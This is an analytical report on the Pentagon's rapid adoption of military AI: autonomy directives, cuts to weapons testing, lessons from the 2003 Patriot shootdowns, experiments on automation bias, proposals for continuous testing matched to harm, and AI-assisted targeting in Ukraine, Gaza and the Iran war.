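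Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a question that a good update to the directive could settle. Under the current directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a person has selected. One example in the directive is a particular formation of enemy tanks. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a formation it spotted 20 minutes ago, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive doesn't specify whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may, a weapon can search an area and choose what to hit while still counting as having a human in the loop.

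It is also unclear how the directive applies to AI agents that plan and carry out many steps before anyone fires. The directive classifies weapons, but in a system like the Agent Network, much of the autonomy may be in the software that connects the weapons.

Congress could settle some of this. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The bill would require autonomous systems to let people supervise and stop them, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also require the Pentagon to track failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

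The Barrier Removal Board can waive only rules that aren't in law, so the difference between a law and a directive matters more than it used to. If the Senate's language passed, the board could not waive the review.

### A command for drones

On 30 September Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. The team preparing it is called Project Agincourt, after the battle in 1415 where English archers with longbows beat a larger French army. (France went on to win the war.)

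The team's leaders set the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command in a one-page memo on 30 November, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, and the team had until 4 December to tell the services how to set up careers in robotics.

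The careers may be the most important part, if Stephen Rosen was right that innovation depends on promotion paths. A drone specialist who could one day run a four-star command would have a good reason to stay, although reaching that rank would take years.

It is unclear how much power the command will have. Vincent reports that creating it requires authorization in law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create it under an existing statute and notify Congress within 60 days. The second account is more specific and cites Space Command, which Trump re-established in 2019, as a precedent. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special powers over budgets and buying that Hegseth wants may need a new law. According to the November memo, if Congress does nothing, the defense secretary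 "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth had ordered the creation of an office for unmanned systems by the start of July. The office now runs Project Agincourt and can recommend how the services should spend their money on drones, but National Law Review expects the services to keep most of the money and do most of the buying. Replicator ran into trouble with a similar arrangement.

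The Senate committee's bill proposes a rival design, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, which would deal with the funding problem. The bill would also give the command authority over operational tests, so people who want the drones would be in charge of some of the tests.

### Fewer people to find the faults

In June the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported on the Pentagon's independent test office, which judges whether new weapons work before troops get them. Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the office from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He said the office had redundant functions and the changes would save $300 million a year.

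The number of posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office oversaw at least 237 programs each year from 2021 to 2024, with 265 in 2024 and then 173 in 2025.

The office oversaw a much smaller share of fast-track programs, which skip some of the usual steps to field weapons sooner. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Barrier Removal Board can't waive the tests that the law requires of major programs, but staff told the auditors that the services could avoid those tests by using the fast track.

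These figures cover weapons of every kind, so they don't show how many AI systems escaped scrutiny. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. Fast-track programs also fall outside the office's formal mandate, and 15 might not be a drop. GAO warned about hidden faults but reported no case of one reaching troops. That is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer people will find fewer faults even if just as many exist.

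Hegseth defended the wider overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense if the only acquisition risk is wasting money. A government can reasonably pay for ten quick prototypes and throw away eight so that soldiers get the other two sooner. But if one of those two has a fault that nobody looked for, the acquisition risk becomes an operational risk for the soldiers who use it.

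GAO's October report looked specifically at AI. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a responsible AI plan with 64 tasks. Twenty-nine of them were unfinished in April 2026, and the division that coordinates the work had filled only three of its ten posts as of February, according to Military Times (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to hire more staff while their office was being restructured. A council meant to help parts of the Pentagon solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still had no charter, although the original plan required one.

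In the same report's survey of ten AI projects, three officials didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems, and four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. The principles call for oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things, and most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow them. The principles come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo doesn't have the force of a department instruction. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when it may be reasonable not to have settled every requirement.

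The Pentagon was neglecting this work before the January strategy made speed the priority. The plan was almost four years old by April 2026, and the council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office. But leaving safeguards unfinished does more harm when software reaches more people sooner. The Pentagon agreed to write the charter and address the staff shortage, and by 22 October it had done neither. Three Democratic senators had written in September that they feared the Pentagon was pushing AI faster than it could govern it.

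### Commanders' doubts and the Pentagon's reply

Some of the caution comes from people who would use these systems. In May, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI to deliver lethal force. Bradley expects AI to help find targets one day, but he said the people using it must be confident that force will go only where they intend, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*.

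Special operations units try out a lot of new equipment, so this concern is unlikely to reflect bureaucratic slowness. Bradley's subordinates were enthusiastic about AI for routine work. The command's acquisition official said they were using it more and more, to enhance operators' judgment rather than replace it. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said commanders are cautious because they want their missions to succeed, and hitting the wrong people is one way to fail.

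One of the Pentagon's two arguments for its course is that delay is dangerous. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The argument is most convincing for drones, which are already attacking troops. It is weaker for software like Project Grant, because the Pentagon hasn't said publicly what threat requires such haste.

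The other part is that people remain in charge. When Bloomberg asked about the targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with the doctrine, which describes the future, but it leaves open which decisions count as critical. It also relies on the person in the loop being able to spot a bad recommendation. That takes training and knowledge of how the system fails, the kind of work that the half-empty responsible AI division was supposed to support.

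In September the Pentagon's chief information officer put careful rules into effect for programmers who use AI. They must treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person has to approve any change that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams also have to record which models they used, so that someone can trace a fault later. The guidance describes AI as a major help to both speed and quality, and it doesn't treat the checks as an obstacle to either. Because it is a Pentagon instruction and not a law, the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive it for an urgent project.

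## Does testing slow adoption or speed it up?

Waiving a check on an urgent project saves time if the software works, but if it doesn't, the people who rely on it discover the fault, rather than the testers. The US Army had a serious example in Iraq in 2003 with the Patriot, an air defense system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. The computer followed programmed rules and didn't learn as today's AI models do, but the crews, like many users of military AI now, had to decide quickly whether to trust a computer's output.

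### The Patriot shootdowns

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the Patriot's own.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a chain of failures. The computer's criteria for recognising these missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The battery then sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery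 also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, so they had a poor picture of what else was in the sky.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the ministry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. MANPRINT is the Army's program for designing equipment around the people who use it, and Hawley worked on the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not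 focused on spotting false alarms.

Later in the war, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the computer had classified as a ballistic missile, bringing the death toll to three. In another incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged the Patriot a substantial success at its main task. It engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, so the two shootdowns amount to an error rate of roughly one in 20,000 flights. But because there were only nine real missiles, two of the eleven US engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. When real threats are rare enough, a system that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong in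 a large share of its alarms.

The board identified three shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The air defense systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to conditions when many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended fixing IFF, linking the systems better, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, and giving operators more control over the Patriot.

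### Whose error was it?

Classifying a jet as a missile was a machine error, and so was the silent failure of the Tornado's IFF. It is less clear that the crew that fired made an **operator error**, a mistake that someone with their training and information should have avoided. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators concluded the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. Another crew with the same training would probably have fired too.

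The organisational errors came earlier and involved many people. Commanders sent the battery into the war without its communications equipment. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them with routine drills, which its own board of inquiry thought far too limited for such a lethal system.

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had even revealed the central problem, which was that the Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's mistakes, but never tested whether they could. The Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged people to trust it without question.

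The Patriot is a better example of what happens when test results reach the engineers but not the users than of what happens without testing.

After the shootdowns, the Army developed new software and tried out a coordination center at battalion headquarters. If the center worked, it would take over firing decisions from the two people in each battery's control van. The Army also began to revise its training to emphasize judgment. But when a unit tried the new software in an operational test, simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent". The unit's training had also gone badly, so it was hard to tell whether the software or the crews caused the problem.

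A trial that exposes failures like these has succeeded, because failures in a simulation don't kill pilots. Hawley describes enormous pressure to approve the software anyway and fix the problems later. Before release, the managers of an Army program had to produce a plan for correcting equipment faults, but no plan was required for training faults, even though the evaluators had concluded that the new software demanded more skill than the Army's training standard provided.

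### Trusting too much and too little

The Patriot crews' reliance on the computer is a standard example of automation bias. This bias can make people act on a machine's bad advice, as the crews did, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A planner who has stopped checking fuel figures might miss a shortage because the software didn't flag it.

The opposite tendency is **algorithm aversion**, rejecting a machine's advice in favor of one's own judgment despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed them.

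Highly accurate machines can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one closely. Better software makes fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of them.

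### What the experiments found

In the largest experiment on this question, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, a task much like the Patriot crews'. They had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. Each person did five practice rounds, then ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of those ten rounds, a teammate then offered a second opinion, and the person could change their answer.

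The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether its advice was right or wrong.

People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after getting its advice. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, but that people who learn a lot about it come to understand its limits. The 16 percent figure is the least certain because very few people scored near the top, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

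These numbers measure how often people changed their minds, and doing so is often sensible. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, people trying to tell aircraft apart averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, barely better than chance. With accuracy that low, they had little to lose by listening to a second opinion.

People also followed advice more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. For AI advice, the difference was less than two percentage points overall, but it was larger among people who already trusted AI.

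Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study.

| In the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that cadets had about an 8 percent chance of following wrong advice, compared with 18 percent for the public. Testing also influenced the cadets more. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was well tested and in 4.6 percent when it wasn't, while similar members of the public switched at about the same rate in both cases.

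The second row of the table probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. The researchers describe the rounds in that row as ones in which the AI disagreed with the person's first answer. But they counted 516 such rounds for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

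Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't confirm this. When practicing the task, the cadets got 77 percent right and the public got 52 percent, although the statistical model adjusts for this difference. The cadets also took part about three years after the public, when chatbots had become common. Cadets who have never commanded anyone may also behave differently from officers with ten years of service.

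*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which 81 officer trainees played a gunner protecting a patrol. They watched short films in which a stranger appeared holding an object such as a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some films had AI-style labels on the objects, which could be right or wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions, apparently because the trainees trusted their own eyes.

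The contrast with the Patriot crew makes sense because the trainees could look at the stranger's hands, while the crew had only a symbol on a screen. That symbol came from the same computer whose judgment they were supposed to check. Many decision-support systems put people in the crew's position, including the officer with the list of fifty suspected launchers.

### Why one round of testing is not enough

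Traditional testing assumes that a system has a known job and will stay roughly the same. Testers can fire a missile at the kinds of target it is meant to hit and expect the next missile to behave similarly. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this approach is obsolete for generative AI models, which do many tasks and change constantly. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 test on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do much better, but if models differ by anything like that much, replacing one with another could greatly change how many errors a headquarters has to catch.

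Showing that errors are rare also takes many trials. If a system gets through *n* realistic trials without an error, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a model makes a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 uses, they need about 3,000 trials without one. To show that its error rate is below the Patriot's, which was one in 20,000 flights, they would need about 60,000 trials, more than all the flights in that war.

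Each new task needs its own trials, because a system that summarises reports well may still plan fuel deliveries badly. A major update can also make old results unreliable, so testers who start from scratch each time will struggle to meet the Pentagon's 30-day target.

### What continuous testing requires

Continuous testing means checking the model again whenever it changes and watching how it performs in use. The naval headquarters with the planning model would start with a few thousand past planning problems with known answers. Courtney (2026) points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the Pentagon's test guidance requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model could score well because it had already seen the answers. The staff would regularly add new problems, including some about sinking tankers and jammed communications,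 so that the set covered more than peacetime.

Much of this can be automated. When the supplier releases a new version, a computer can run it through the whole set overnight and list the problems that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The headquarters' contract must allow it to keep the old version while somebody examines that list.

The planners who use the model need testing too. A supervisor could slip 20 faulty plans into a month's work and count how many the planners catch. If the model makes a serious error in 2 percent of its plans and the planners miss a quarter of the faulty ones, about 0.5 percent of all plans go ahead with a serious error. Suppose a new model makes serious errors in only 1 percent of its plans, but the errors are so convincing that the planners miss three quarters of them. The result would be worse, because 0.75 percent of all plans would go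 ahead with a serious error. A test of the software alone would show only that the new model's error rate was half the old one's.

Finally, the headquarters needs a record of what the model recommended, what the planners did and what happened next. It also needs a named person who can restrict or stop the model's use. That person has to tell both the users and the engineers about known faults, which the Army failed to do with the Patriot. This work takes skilled people, and the Pentagon's oversight offices have been losing them.

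Some of the delay that people blame on testing comes from repeating it. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, says each US service sets its own standard of evidence. If the Air Force has approved an AI tool that predicts when aircraft engines will need repair, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers don't even have to read the Air Force's results. They may also have to reformat their own data before they can begin. When the Army approves a tool for office networks, the approval doesn't cover the same tool on a device in the field.

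A ship's turbine needs some tests that an aircraft engine doesn't, but the Navy shouldn't have to redo all the testing. Courtney recommends tiered certification. Common rules on what counts as good evidence could make approvals much faster without removing any useful tests. The Barrier Removal Board, by contrast, deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay.

### The case for learning by early use

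Some officers think waiting is riskier. Captains Maggie Smith and Teddy MacDonald wrote in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that "short-term risk aversion is really long-term risk seeking." They feared that if the United States held back, China would end up with better weapons and a stronger economy. They also pointed to Tesla, which put its self-driving software on public roads early, expecting the cars to improve as they gathered data. But they thought premature use of AI in war could threaten American values as seriously as a rival's breakthrough could threaten security, and they wanted the ethics debated before anyone used AI weapons.

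Early use does reveal things that trials can't, because users find odd uses, bad menus and missing data that no tester would think of. Soldiers and technologists worked together from the start on the Pentagon's program for linking its command centers, which Plumb and Horowitz cite as a success.

But the comparison with Tesla makes learning by use look easier than it is for a military. Tesla's cars send back data from ordinary roads every day, whereas a force at peace gets almost no data about combat, and an enemy will try to behave in ways that nobody predicted from the data. Using a system can also make people too confident in it, as had happened in the Army with the Patriot by 2003, after about twenty years of service that included one war. Learning by use works best when mistakes are frequent, visible and minor, which is true of typing errors in a travel form but not of friendly fire.

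The opposing argument is that testing can speed up adoption. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has identified how it fails, and then bypass it. A force could deploy a model within its 30-day deadline but fail to adopt it, finding six months later that its officers had gone back to their spreadsheets.

The evidence that testing speeds adoption is suggestive. The West Point cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a supposedly well-tested adviser. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The officers trusted the AI more when it was precise, when people kept some control over it and when it had outside oversight, especially international oversight. But these are survey answers, and nobody has yet shown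 that well-tested tools spread faster through a real force. GenAI.mil and Maven both gained users very quickly while the Pentagon's safeguards were unfinished, so people will adopt some tools without waiting for proof.

The cadets also responded to a description of testing, without seeing any results, so a sales brochure could have the same effect. Testing helps a force only if what the force tells users about it is true. Otherwise, the force gains users who trust the tool more than they should.

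Testing probably delays the first use of a tool but makes lasting use more likely. Which effect matters more depends on how bad the tool's mistakes are.

### Matching the evidence to the harm

A force could ask for more evidence when an error would do more harm and be harder to undo. The scheme below shows how this might work, with invented numbers. Harm is in points, and the force accepts an average loss of 0.1 points each time someone uses a tool. The highest acceptable error rate is then

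0.1 / (harm from an error × share of errors that nobody can undo in time).

The last column gives the number of error-free trials needed to be about 95 percent confident of meeting that rate.

| Tool | Harm from an error | Share nobody can undo | Highest error rate | Error-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report-writing tool | 10 | 10% | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Logistics planner | 100 | 50% | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
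| Target recommender | 10,000 | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The report-writing tool could go into use within days, since a supervisor can correct most bad reports. (Real testers would run more than 30 trials and allow a few errors.)

Testing the logistics planner takes weeks or months, though later versions take much less time if the headquarters has kept its set of test problems. The planner could also start with deliveries that are easy to reverse, such as those made by truck, since a truck sent to the wrong depot can turn around, while a tanker sent to the wrong ocean may not get back in time.

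The force cannot run 300,000 realistic trials of the target recommender, so it has to make each error less likely to kill someone. Suppose a second team checks every recommendation against separate information, such as fresh drone footage, and catches 99 percent of the mistakes. An error rate of one in 1,000 would then be acceptable for the software, and demonstrating it would take about 3,000 trials. The force would also need evidence that the team catches 99 percent, and an officer looking at the same screen would not count as a separate check. Limiting the tool to one kind of target far from any civilians might cut the harm from an error to 1,000 points and the trials to 300. Such a limit would also prevent the kind of broad criteria that led to the loss of the Tornado.

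The scheme can also account for the risk of inaction. In a desperate war, a commander might accept an average loss of 1 point per use of the logistics planner instead of 0.1, which would cut the required trials from 1,500 to 150. That could be the right decision, and the commander would at least be making it openly.

A tool's place in the table depends on how people use it. The analyst whose chatbot produced a false intelligence report was using it as a report-writing tool, but US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after that report. For that job, the chatbot needed evidence closer to what a tool that recommends targets would need.

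## What did rapid adoption bring in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran?

Ukraine, Israel and the United States have all used AI to find or hit targets in recent wars, and none has published trials on anything close to the scale a target recommender would need. They hurried for different reasons. Ukraine was losing territory, Israel wanted more targets than its analysts could find by hand, and the United States wanted to cripple Iran's forces before they could respond.

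### Ukraine

After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukrainian soldiers began by attaching grenades to commercial quadcopters. The moderator of *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations panel, said that this arguably enabled the country to survive until its factories could make military drones.

Software changed just as fast. Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines reports from drones, satellites and other sensors, was already in use when the fighting intensified, and updates to it arrived in days rather than months. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how Delta's developers added features such as automated target recognition while units were using the system in combat.

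Jamming gave Ukraine a strong reason to add automatic guidance to its drones. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and a Russian jammer can cut the radio link just before the drone arrives. With automatic guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. A human is still in the loop, as with a fire-and-forget missile, because the pilot chooses the target.

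The best public figures on hit rates are estimates from early 2025. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the London defense institute RUSI, wrote in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's video-steered drones failed to reach their targets. Even so, they credited small drones with 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven.

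Bondar's estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial. Units may save their guided drones for easier targets, and a drone that reaches a tank may not destroy it. But the gap is so large that the benefit is probably real, even if the true figure is well below 75 percent.

Ukraine accepted heavy losses of equipment while it learned, which Watling and Reynolds estimated in 2023 at about 10,000 drones a month. Learning by use suits cheap drones fairly well, because a failed drone crashes in a field and its pilot knows within minutes. The soldiers who choose the equipment also suffer if it doesn't work, so they have good reason to report its faults.

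Some faults were harder to see. Early in the war, Ukrainian soldiers coordinated over WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. According to Kreps, the apps leaked information about who was communicating, which Russian forces could exploit. The government did not ban Telegram from state-issued devices until September 2024, two and a half years into the invasion. Kreps expects the same problem if units start using public AI services at the front.

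Drones in Ukraine are also much less autonomous than talk of swarms suggests. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that he couldn't point to a true AI-enabled swarm anywhere in the world. In Ukraine, one operator might control five or perhaps ten drones at once. Software that locks on to a vehicle can lose it in smoke or poor light, and may be unable to identify whose vehicle it is following.

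Better targeting has not won the war for Ukraine either. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) ask why the model of war built on fast, precise targeting had not already made Russian defenses collapse. They think this model plays a supporting role against an army that relies on mass. Russia has also been learning. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel, described credible reports that Russia had added AI-enabled features to Iranian-designed attack drones and was supplying the improved versions to Iran.

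### Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military began a bombing campaign and soon needed more targets than it had prepared. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who worked on Project Maven in its early days, said American commanders face the same problem about two weeks into a war, when they have gone through the prepared list and the demand for new targets begins.

Israel used at least two decision-support systems to meet this demand. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender recommends people it links to Hamas or similar groups. Both sort through far more data than analysts could review. Feldstein recalled a figure of about a million recorded phone calls a day. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a new system produced 100 in a day.

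Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'*, a 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved its wide use after checking several hundred of the names and finding about 90 percent correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure it belonged to a man.

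In Abraham's account, the other 10 percent is the share of sampled names that Lavender had wrongly linked to a militant group. People often quote it as an error rate for strikes, as Feldstein did on the panel. The error rate for strikes could be higher, for instance if a suspect had left the building, or lower if analysts threw out some of the wrong names. If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake. Israel hasn't published how many of them it attacked.

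The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said in 2024 that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied that the database was a list of people approved for attack.

The disagreement is partly about what to call the software, but more importantly about whether analysts really examined each name. Records of how long they spent and how many names they rejected would help settle that, but none are public. Kreps raises a similar problem with Gospel, since public reporting doesn't establish what data it uses. If commanders can't trace a recommendation to its sources either, they will struggle to explain why a strike happened or to learn from a bad one.

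The destruction in Gaza is a poor measure of how accurate the AI was. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde write that by late 2023 it was about twice that of the Hiroshima bombing, and they treat this as a reason to doubt claims of precision. But much of the harm to civilians depended on how many deaths people decided to accept. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which the military denies. Under a rule like that, even a perfect list of militants would lead to many civilian deaths.

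### Project Maven and the war with Iran

The closest American equivalent of these systems is the Maven Smart System. Project Maven started in 2017 with about 45 people, and its first algorithms for drone footage went from training to live operations in under a year, according to Kreps. Palantir later expanded the software to help plan strikes. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was added to the system in late 2024. Commanders could then ask for a ranked list of the most important targets of one kind, such as radar stations.

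By 2026 Maven was combining at least 150 sources of information. Shanahan said object detection is still at its core, and that it's fair to ask how much of the rest is AI and how much is ordinary software for merging data.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, called this nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The total passed 13,000 over 38 days. The White House was counting targets, which news reports often call strikes, but one target may take several weapons.

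It isn't clear how many of the first 1,000 targets in the Iran war came from AI. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. But The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* says the Post reported that the system suggested "hundreds" of targets, and gives 1,000 as the number struck. The lower figure is safer to use, especially since planners had identified some of the sites years earlier.

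The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) is the fullest account of how the targeting worked, and draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Together with Klare, The Decoder and the panel, it gives a fairly good picture of which people or systems did each job.

| Step | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
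| Build a picture of the enemy | Combined images, radar signals and intercepted communications, and detected objects | Collected intelligence and maintained the databases |
| Propose targets | Listed sites and ranked them by importance | Set priorities and supplied sites from existing lists |
| Plan the strike | Suggested a weapon and the best-placed unit, and reportedly assessed the legal grounds | Reviewed the plan, with specialists and lawyers |
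| Approve it | Displayed the options | Decided, usually at the level of a three-star commander |
| Carry it out | Helped to pass on the orders | Launched the weapons |
| Check the results | Read damage reports and drew up new target lists | Judged whether the strike had worked |

The last column describes what people were supposed to do, but some of them had very little time to do it. In earlier wars, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and checking how well each one fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, staff using Maven did much of that work in several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times.

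Feldstein estimated that hitting 1,000 targets in a day leaves about 70 seconds for each decision (the exact figure is 86). Either figure would hold only if one person approved every target in turn on the day itself. Twenty officers working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each target, and planners had chosen many of the sites in advance. Nobody has published the real review times.

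The Pentagon has also credited another model, xAI's Grok. In a June court statement, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley said Grok had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in four days. He didn't explain how, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). The government filed the statement to help defeat a lawsuit that could shut down a power plant serving xAI's data centers, so it had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable. US forces may have used Grok alongside Claude, whose maker was by then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

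AI also had less dramatic uses. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command told lawmakers that AI had quickly turned highly classified intelligence into versions that drone operators were allowed to see, National Herald reported. Mistakes in this task could also be serious, but the task addresses a delay unrelated to choosing targets.

### What the speed achieved

Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that a campaign of this speed and size would have been impossible, or almost impossible, without AI. This is probably too strong, since the United States managed about half as much on the opening day in 2003, years before Maven existed. AI may well explain a good part of the difference, but so could better weapons, more aircraft or a longer list of prepared targets.

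Maven processed about 20 billion tokens (small pieces of text) on its peak day, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. Peak daily use rose by 4,425 percent, to about 45 times its earlier level. These figures measure how much text the models handled, and the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what Maven produced.

The strikes did great damage to Iran's conventional forces. Shanahan said Iran had decided not to fight on those terms. It instead used thousands of cheap drones, apparently without any AI, and attacked oil and gas sites in the Gulf along with the tanker aircraft and radars that support American air power. McAuliffe thought the damage to Qatar's gas facilities would set back production for years. Three months into the war, the two sides were in an uneasy ceasefire.

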